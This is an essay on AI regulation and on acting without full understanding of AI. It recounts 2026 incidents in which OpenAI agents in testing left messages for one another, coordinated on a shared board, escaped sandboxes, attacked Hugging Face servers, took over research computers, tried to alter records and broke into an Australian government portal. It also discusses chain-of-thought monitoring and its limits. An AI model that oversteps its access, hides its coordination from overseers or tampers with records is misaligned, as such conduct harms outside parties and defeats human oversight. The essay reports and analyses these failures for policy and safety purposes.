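Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the often revealing text in which it works through a problem before it acts. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued because it might help with the goal, while others called the plan unethical and left. But the text isn't always an accurate account of the model's reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time. Monitoring the chain of thought is therefore useful only as long as models write down the reasoning that matters, in words that people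 or other programs can follow.

Even many clean tests can mislead if the runs affect each other. Suppose a company runs 3,000 agents separately and none breaks out, suggesting a breakout rate below about one in 1,000. If it later launches 30,000 agents at the same time, it should expect at most about 30 to break out, if each acts alone. In a July incident, one agent left a message where others could see it. More than 50 joined the conversation within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part. They shared discoveries that few of them would have made alone.

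### How OpenAI lost track of its agents

Trial and error was safe with bread because bakers could notice, limit and correct any harm. The Hugging Face incident tested whether OpenAI could do the same with harm caused by its agents.

The trouble began on 12 May, two months before the attack, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in a software store they all used. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet through the same store. A team at OpenAI saw both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the people who dealt with the next problem didn't know about the messages or see why they mattered.

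On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents put the store out of action. OpenAI's security staff closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store. In doing so, they accidentally erased the agents' message board. The company resumed its tests, and by 8 July agents had made a new board and were back on the internet.

Between 11 and 13 July about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intruders had reached its data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI's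 investigators to the agents, and a day later they linked them to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI discovered the link when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

The victim noticed the attack first, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it. By then the attack had ended without OpenAI stopping it. Wijk and colleagues say that it died down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and they don't know why so many ended then. Other agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a group of its research computers before the company began shutting down the tests on 19 July.

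OpenAI had intended its sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which the agents worked, to limit what could go wrong, and it thought they gave it a worst-case bound. A pressure cooker's safety valve works whatever is in the pot, partly because food doesn't try to jam it. These agents were looking for weaknesses in software, the skill the test measured, and they combined several that nobody had known about. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but a bound of this kind has to hold against any weaknesses the agents may discover, as well as those its designers know about.

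A better understanding of the model might have helped prevent the attack, but OpenAI could have acted on much less. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. Its position in late May was like that of the radium company in New Jersey, where some people knew enough to be worried and the work continued. OpenAI had programs that checked models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it didn't run them on these tests. It says its current programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved those programs with the incident in mind, and a monitor usually performs better on a failure its designers have just studied than on the next one.

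### Eighty-three days to report a break-in

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government portal in June. The portal publishes statistics for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines, and it broke in when it couldn't get some of the figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

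| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

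OpenAI found the break-in by searching the records of billions of runs for behaviour it had not intended. It then took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the delay by saying it was validating and investigating the facts. It wrote to an address where members of the public can report security problems. The government was slow too. Its systems had not detected the intrusion, as the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, acknowledged in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and his office learned of it nine days after the agency received OpenAI's message.

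The known damage was small. The agent saw non-public statistics and internal files, and OpenAI's review found no sign that it had seen patients' records. But ITPro notes that the portal doesn't hold information about individuals, so the site's contents limited the harm. There is no reason to think that the agent would have stopped if the files had been more sensitive.

Three months is a long time for a harm to go unreported, though it is short compared with the delays for asbestos and radium. Unlike those materials, an AI agent leaves a record of what it does. OpenAI could find out in August what had happened in June, whereas a doctor in 1925 could not look up how much radium a woman had swallowed in 1918. This gives AI developers an advantage over earlier industries, provided that they read the records and the agents don't alter them.

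### Have the corrections worked?

Supporters of trial and error can make a fair case from these incidents. Nobody is known to have been hurt. OpenAI found its mistakes, published an account of the first one, and let outsiders examine it. It isolated the model that had led the attack and delayed further training. It now requires programs to monitor the chain of thought whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to halt the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

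There is some evidence that monitoring AI models in real time helps companies report intrusions sooner. In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now watches its models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to inform the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026). Notification had taken 83 days for the Medicare portal. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

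Most of this evidence comes from the companies. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and did not examine its remedies. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the ways of cheating that it has observed, but that excludes any it has missed. Outsiders may also not hear about every incident. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that both companies admitted in October that they could choose whether to report an incident like this. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to report, and the Australian government promised one in November.

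The first attempt at a correction, in early July, is the clearest evidence of what makes a correction work. The security staff repaired the damage they could see within days, but had to start again because they didn't know that agents were cooperating. They needed the observation their colleagues had made in May, and someone with the authority to keep the tests stopped until they understood it. They didn't need to know which circuits in the model had caused the cooperation.

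Both incidents also happened during internal tests, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI never meant to release. In medicine, a trial is the safe way to gain a track record because it exposes a limited number of volunteers who have agreed to the risk. OpenAI's tests exposed a company and a government that had not agreed to it. They resembled the farmers' trial of a living fungus, in which even a small plot could infect every hive. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would have taken effect too late in both cases.

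The faster a failure can spread, the sooner developers must detect it. Two days was soon enough to warn New South Wales about an intrusion into a research database. At Hugging Face, agents first ran commands on a server on 11 July and had spread across several groups of the company's computers by the next day. A 30-minute deadline would be fast enough for an attack like that, but the 30 minutes begin only when a monitor raises the alarm.

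## How the argument is used in the dispute over AI

In June 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He said that nobody had invented turbojets in 1930, just as nobody had yet invented human-level AI. According to TechSpot, he added that "turbo jets were eventually made incredibly reliable and safe". NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity* reports that he said people were worried because they couldn't imagine how anyone could make AI safe.

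LeCun's version of the argument from human progress relies on people's ability to detect and correct failures. The bakers never had to understand yeast, but LeCun expects engineers to learn what they need by building and refining the machine. He and the AI researcher Andrew Ng had made a similar case that spring, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng said, and LeCun agreed, that newer language models had become much less toxic than older ones and that working harder on safety would be more constructive than a pause.

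LeCun also told the BBC that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it". To follow this advice, developers would have to judge a system's safety before building it, and his comparison suggests they can't. The advice also leaves the judgement to the company that wants to build the system.

### How jet travel became safe

The history of the turbojet supports LeCun. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, but he could not have explained how to make one reliable. His first engine ran in 1937. The engines in Germany's wartime Me 262 fighter lasted about 25 hours at best. Engineers found better alloys and designs by running engines until they failed, and later engines ran for thousands of hours.

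Passengers on the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, faced a different danger. The Comet entered service with the British airline BOAC in May 1952. It flew at up to 40,000 feet, about twice as high as many propeller airliners, so its cabin had to hold more pressure against the thin air outside. Every flight stretched the cabin's metal and then relaxed it.

In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta and killed 43 people. Investigators blamed the storm. In January 1954 another broke up near Elba, in clear weather, and killed 35. BOAC grounded its Comets while engineers made about 50 changes to guard against every cause they could think of, including fire. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a third Comet broke up near Naples and killed all 21 people on board, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

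The Royal Navy raised much of the Elba wreck from the seabed. Government engineers at Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split. The stress at the corners of its openings was much higher than the designers had calculated, and repeated flights had started cracks there.

De Havilland had tested the Comet's cabin for metal fatigue before the plane carried any passengers, and one section survived about 18,000 simulated flights. But engineers had earlier put that section under twice the normal pressure to check its strength, which stretched the metal at the corners and made it more resistant to cracking. The cabins the company sold had not been strengthened in this way, and the two Comets lost in 1954 had made about 1,300 and 900 flights.

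A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958. By then regulators were asking manufacturers for better evidence about metal fatigue. American rules adopted in 1956 let a manufacturer show either that the structure would not crack during its working life or that the aircraft could survive the failure of a main part. Engineers can show the second, and so put a bound on the worst case, without a complete theory of how cracks begin.

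Refinement made jet travel safe because a government could ground the aircraft, outsiders investigated the crashes, and manufacturers had to satisfy a regulator before airlines could sell tickets again. Anyone who uses the turbojet as an argument against regulating AI has to leave out these conditions. Engineers also had time to learn because each crash destroyed only one aircraft. BOAC in March 1954 and OpenAI in July 2026 made much the same mistake. Both repaired what they could think of and resumed before they knew the cause. If one cracked window could have brought down every Comet in the air, resuming flights would have done far more harm.

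Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws the opposite lesson from aviation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for technical tests and audits of frontier models, like those for airplanes, and wants the government to block models that fail. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replies that aircraft and drug regulators take years to approve a product. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling the idea "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicting that China would win. He is right that a review lasting years would not suit models that companies replace within months. That is a reason to want fast tests, but they also need to be good, since the Comet shows what can happen when a technology is used without good tests.

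### Leaving it to the courts

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defended a broader version of LeCun's position in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He made an exception for cases where someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites Thierer's warning about policy guided by "fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios".

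Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks the law is already mostly ready for AI. People who suffer harm can sue, and criminal law applies whatever tool the criminal uses. "Fraud is still fraud," he writes. "Harm is still harm." He wants new technology to prompt only rare, modest and general changes to the law. Legislators who write special rules for a new technology cannot gather the detailed, changing information they need, and large companies tend to shape the rules in their own favour. The rules also go out of date, because agencies find it slow and risky to amend them.

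Dickinson, like LeCun, relies on harms being detected and corrected, but by judges rather than engineers. Courts can do this well when harms are frequent and modest. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, that person can show a judge what it wrote, and the ruling will guide other companies. But a lawsuit begins after the injury. Some of the New Jersey dial painters sued the radium company, which settled with five of them in 1928, when nothing could save their lives. A court can do even less about a harm that nobody can trace to its source, or one so large that no company could pay for it.

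His historical cases are the printing press, popular magazines and the elevator. People did fear these more than they needed to, but asbestos, radium and leaded petrol would support the opposite conclusion. The elevator is also a poor example of a technology adopted without special measures. Elisha Otis won public trust in the 1850s with a brake that caught the platform if the rope broke, and many cities later required inspections.

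### Resilience instead of prohibition

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also oppose most restrictions on building AI, but they want governments to prepare for harm. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They expect organisations to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones. If a robot asked to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone let it run a factory.

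Here the safeguard is track-record knowledge, which people gain in steps. This sensibly describes how a hospital might adopt a diagnostic tool, but it fits the Hugging Face attack badly, because nobody had trusted the agents with Hugging Face's servers. The agents broke in during a test, which was supposed to be the harmless stage, and some tried to alter the records people would have used to judge them. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated deception by AI systems and called it "a mere engineering problem", but engineers have not yet solved it.

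They describe the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) as speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the question. Early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That risk was speculative because the asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more observations settled the question. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet.

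Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Gardiner that people sometimes have no reliable probabilities. For AI catastrophes, there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, and forecasters' guesses can differ by a factor of ten or more. In such cases, Gardiner would guard against the worst outcome if the threat is realistic and people can do without the gains they would give up. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no damage, whichever side is right, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They call this approach resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes.

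Narayanan and Kapoor reject what they call nonproliferation, or limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it. They argue that the limits would be hard to enforce because many organisations already have the necessary knowledge. Where the limits did work, they would leave a few organisations in control of AI, and a failure at one of them could affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a state should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

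*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the argument's comparison of AI with earlier technologies. It makes the fair point that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this wouldn't show that AI resembles those technologies. The post still accepts that the policies may be right, partly because defenders will need powerful AI too.

Resilience works only for harms that a society can survive and governments have prepared for. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues for resilience but admits that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. It warns that policymakers who don't invest may be forced into "extraordinary actions" such as nonproliferation, which it still considers more onerous and less effective. Its case against prohibition therefore depends partly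 on investment that most governments have not made.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 call for a pause, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories want governments to prohibit its development until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun.

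As worded, the signatories' demand does not require full understanding. Scientists could agree that a system is safe and controllable because they have a worst-case bound on what it can do, even if they can't explain most of its computations. A broad consensus also allows some dissent and some remaining risk. Because the prohibition would cover one technology that doesn't exist yet, the history of yeast and aspirin isn't evidence against it. In practice, the demand could come close to requiring full understanding if scientists refused to agree until they could explain everything.

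Critics ask who would decide that the consensus exists. The signatories name no institution or threshold. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that nobody could turn the statement into policy. Its defenders can reply that a statement of a few dozen words sets a goal and leaves the details to legislators, and that governments already rely on scientific panels to summarise what is known about the climate. But climate scientists agree much more than AI researchers do. When three winners of the same prize disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, policy depends on who bears the burden of proof. Hinton's doubts help to keep the prohibition in place under the statement, while LeCun's help to prevent one under permissionless innovation.

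The other common objection is that nobody can show that a superintelligence is safe without building it, so the prohibition would be permanent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed, answered that the proposal only requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. Researchers can also gather evidence without building the most dangerous version. The physicists at Los Alamos ruled out igniting the atmosphere before they tested a bomb, and AI researchers can study weaker models. However, weaker models may fail differently from stronger ones, just as earlier bomb tests did not reveal the danger of Castle Bravo's new fuel.

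If the critics are right that only building a superintelligence would reveal whether it is safe, the prohibition would sacrifice a great deal if it is safe. But that doesn't make building one any safer, and even a small trial could be disastrous if people could not correct a failure. The objection is stronger against people who think a failure could be contained, because they have more to learn from trying.

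*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill that would go further, which US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems below that level until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need approval before deploying such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

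The permanent ban is stricter than the full-understanding standard, because only a new law could lift it, however much people learned about AI. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* quotes Sanders telling the Senate in December that AI might proceed safely without new laws, but that he would "be rather safe than sorry". TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts his ban with OpenAI's idea of gradually raising the limits on AI as safety techniques improve.

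Enforcing the ban would take a good deal of knowledge. The bill's definition covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Computers have long beaten people at particular tasks, so officials would have to decide how many tasks are enough. They would also have to judge what a system could do before it had done it.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

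Dario Amodei wants to slow AI without stopping it, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September. The first is that AI had begun to help build its successors so effectively that progress might "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The second is the Hugging Face attack, which convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet, though he gives no calculation for this.

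He proposes three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei also thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models, he says, can teach researchers a lot, and studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is an argument from option value, since waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime.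 He is probably too dismissive of the earlier models. In 2022 researchers at his own company learned a lot about superposition from networks far smaller than any commercial one.

He turned the plan into a legislative proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. The table lists his five principles and the knowledge each would depend on. Its account of the principles follows InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

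| Proposal | What people would need to know |
|---|---|
| Companies assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before release | How bad the outcome could be, and how likely |
| Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models and can have them blocked | How the model behaves under test |
| Evaluators work inside the companies | Whether safeguards are working, and what has gone wrong |
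| A new model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps to build its successors | Whatever tests reveal in that time |
| Regulators can block training or use if capabilities pass a threshold without matching safeguards | Whether safeguards have kept up with capabilities |

None of these requires anyone to explain the model's internal computations, although doing so would help with most of them. Amodei accepts that people "can never reduce risks to precisely zero". His fifth principle resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, because its cap depends on evidence. The waiting period is cruder, since it ends after a set number of days whether or not anyone has learned anything. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

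Other company leaders mostly welcomed the September essay. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who promised to admit evaluators too, and from Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto Romero quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. InfoCom notes that Trump has also warned that strict rules would hold back American progress and let China catch up. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China.

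Unlike LeCun's argument, Trump's reply depends only on the claim that a rival would gain from an American delay, not on whether people understand AI or can correct its failures. That could be a good reason not to slow down alone, but it doesn't apply if rivals slow down too, and a dangerous system would still be dangerous to the country that wins. The White House and several companies did later agree on a voluntary accord that included steps like Amodei's.

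Critics on the other side doubt that companies will restrain themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but points out that Anthropic was winning it. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects both Trump's view that AI needs no regulation and the idea of leaving the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI.

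Anthropic's lobbying gave these critics some evidence. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Politico report on a draft bill that the company circulated in October. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That would have put a heavy burden of proof on the government. In June, for example, nobody could have shown that an attack on Hugging Face was imminent. Amodei's November proposals would give regulators considerably more power.

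Amodei says he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would discover that he was wrong. Mowshowitz asks for a better safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This request is reasonable, and it also applies to LeCun's promise not to build anything unsafe.

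### Regulators can't wait for full understanding either

Dickinson complains that regulators of new technology end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". Defenders of regulation can answer him by applying the argument from human progress to safety rules. If people may use a technology before they fully understand it, because waiting would deny them its benefits, then governments may adopt a safety rule before they fully understand the technology, because waiting would leave people unprotected. Congress limited the pressure in boilers without a complete theory of steam, and Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market without knowing how it injures a fetus.

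This reversed argument has the same gap as the original. It shows that ignorance doesn't rule out all restrictions, but not whether a particular restriction is wise. As with bread, people need to be able to notice if the rule does harm, limit the damage and change course. Dickinson has good reason to doubt that they can, because a rule's harm is often hard to see and agencies are slow to revise their rules.

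A duty to report break-ins within two days passes this test more easily than a permanent ban on superintelligence. If the reporting duty turns out to be useless, companies will have wasted some staff time, whereas a mistaken ban might deprive people of cures for diseases without their ever knowing it. Unlike an extinction, the ban could be reversed, but that would not help the people who had died in the meantime.

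People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same ignorance. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, start from much the same premise as Dickinson. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports their argument that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future. Dickinson infers that governments should mostly leave AI to existing law. Westover and Sheffield fear that approvals would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", and want the dangerous development halted. Since both positions rest on the same lack of knowledge, the choice between them must depend mainly on how bad a failure could be and whether anyone could correct it.

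### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Many researchers want governments to base AI policy on evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that this demand can become a way to avoid acting. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s asked for more evidence to delay regulation. If officials must meet too high a standard of evidence before they act, they will neglect the risks that are hardest to study.

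Casper and his colleagues add that the available evidence about AI is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose about their own models, and researchers find it easier to measure familiar harms than new ones. OpenAI's later 83-day silence about the Australian portal illustrates the problem. For most of that time, an official looking for evidence that AI agents break into government systems would not have found this case.

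They propose starting with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals for regulators, including registers of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. A government can justify them without first proving that AI is dangerous, because these measures are meant to find out whether it is.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defend the evidence-based approach in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* later in 2025. They want scientific understanding to inform policy, and policy to help produce evidence faster. They recommend that governments encourage companies to test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices. They also recommend that governments monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers who look for faults.

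The two groups therefore recommend many of the same measures, and so do Narayanan and Kapoor, who call for "evidence-seeking policies" and would judge every AI policy partly by whether it helps people learn. They don't settle how much governments should restrict in the meantime. Bommasani's group worries more about acting on hype, and Casper's about waiting for proof that companies have little reason to supply. The balance depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, officials can collect complaints for a year and then write a rule. But if agents can spread through a company's computers in a day, waiting a year could be too late, and officials would need the power to stop a test while they investigate.

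## What AI rules require to be known before a system is trained or released

In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had guardrails that a third party approved. In his motion, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he accuses OpenAI of providing a service "without fully knowing how it works". But his condition for ending the halt doesn't require full understanding, because a company could install such guardrails without being able to explain its model.

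The main laws and company policies on frontier AI also mostly require evidence of what a model does and how well its developer can control it. They differ in who can see the evidence and what happens if it is weak.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released earlier into compliance. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches.

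Developers can comply by following a code of practice that the Commission published in 2025. Before putting a model on the market, those who follow it send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. They don't need the office's approval first, but the Commission can later restrict the model or have it withdrawn.

One line in the Act comes close to requiring mechanistic understanding. The developer's technical documentation must cover the model's design, including "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". Read literally, this could require developers to explain what billions of weights are for, which none can do, but the words "as applicable" suggest that legislators expected less.

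California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own framework or misleads the public about a catastrophic risk, but no official decides whether the evidence is good enough to release a model.

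Companies must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Such incidents include those that kill or injure people, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models deceiving their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, which the company took 83 days to report, probably would not have met the definition.

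In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules. The framework covers the models OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test, was such a case.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. How much they reveal will depend on what the auditors check. Auditors can fairly easily confirm that a company followed its own procedures, but they will find it much harder to determine whether those procedures keep anyone safe.

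The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so the companies that signed it can violate it without breaking the law. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, the six signatories promised to "self-police".

The American government has sometimes been stricter than its written rules. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models. *What Should Be Done*, by the former White House adviser Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, argues that the testing worked as compulsory licensing. The administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's newest model, Fable, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. Ball writes that nobody, including the officials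 who gave permission, knew what a company had to show to get it. He expected officials to refuse every time until somebody wrote a standard.

He was too pessimistic, since OpenAI released the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September. But his complaint shows one way a modest rule can turn into something like the full-understanding standard. If officials never say what evidence would be enough, they can always ask for more.

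### California's advice on acting under uncertainty

SB 53 follows much of the advice in a report that Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter bill. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) start from experts' disagreement about how likely AI is to cause severe and possibly irreversible harm. They also consider the science of testing AI immature. Medicine has stronger scientific foundations, so its regulators can insist on randomised trials.

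They therefore want officials to use evidence from simulations, models, adversarial tests and the history of comparable technologies, as well as from harms that have already happened. An official who follows this advice doesn't need to wait for an agent to damage a hospital's computers if agents have repeatedly done so in a realistic simulation.

Counting simulations and historical comparisons as evidence makes it possible to act earlier, but it also allows weaker evidence. A simulation is only as good as its assumptions, and someone looking for a historical comparison can choose asbestos to argue for caution or the elevator to argue against it.

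Bommasani and colleagues propose collecting better evidence under the motto "trust but verify". Like Bommasani's later article in *Science*, the report recommends more disclosure by companies and protection for outside researchers. It also calls for whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harms after release, because even perfectly designed policies can't prevent every serious harm. It advises officials to act on design choices before they become hard to reverse, and to be ready to change any threshold that decides which companies a rule covers.

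The report deliberately takes no position on any bill, and its principles don't settle how much evidence would justify blocking a model. SB 53 has a similar gap, because it gives officials no power to stop a release even if the company discloses a serious danger.

### How to build a safety case

Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power often have to write a safety case as well as hand over test results. A safety case is the kind of argument that Mowshowitz wants from Anthropic. It has to be defensible and apply to a given context, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use the method to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. This standard allows some risk and some ignorance.

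A safety case has three parts: a claim, an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each of these. Suppose a company wants to train agents to repair software. Its main claim is that the agents will not damage anyone else's computers during training. The argument could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sandbox has no connection to the internet | Engineers inspect the network, and the company's strongest model tries for a week to get out |
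| If an agent does get out, a monitor will pause the run before it does damage | The monitor catches 990 of 1,000 staged escapes within a minute |
| The agents have no other route to outside computers | Staff list and test every service that the agents can use |

If all three claims are true, the main claim is very likely true. They require the company to understand its own network well, but they don't require anyone to know why an agent might try to escape.

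The third claim is the hardest to support, because listing routes doesn't prove that the list is complete. OpenAI's agents got out through a software store the company had provided for them. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which are largely lists of known problems and precautions.

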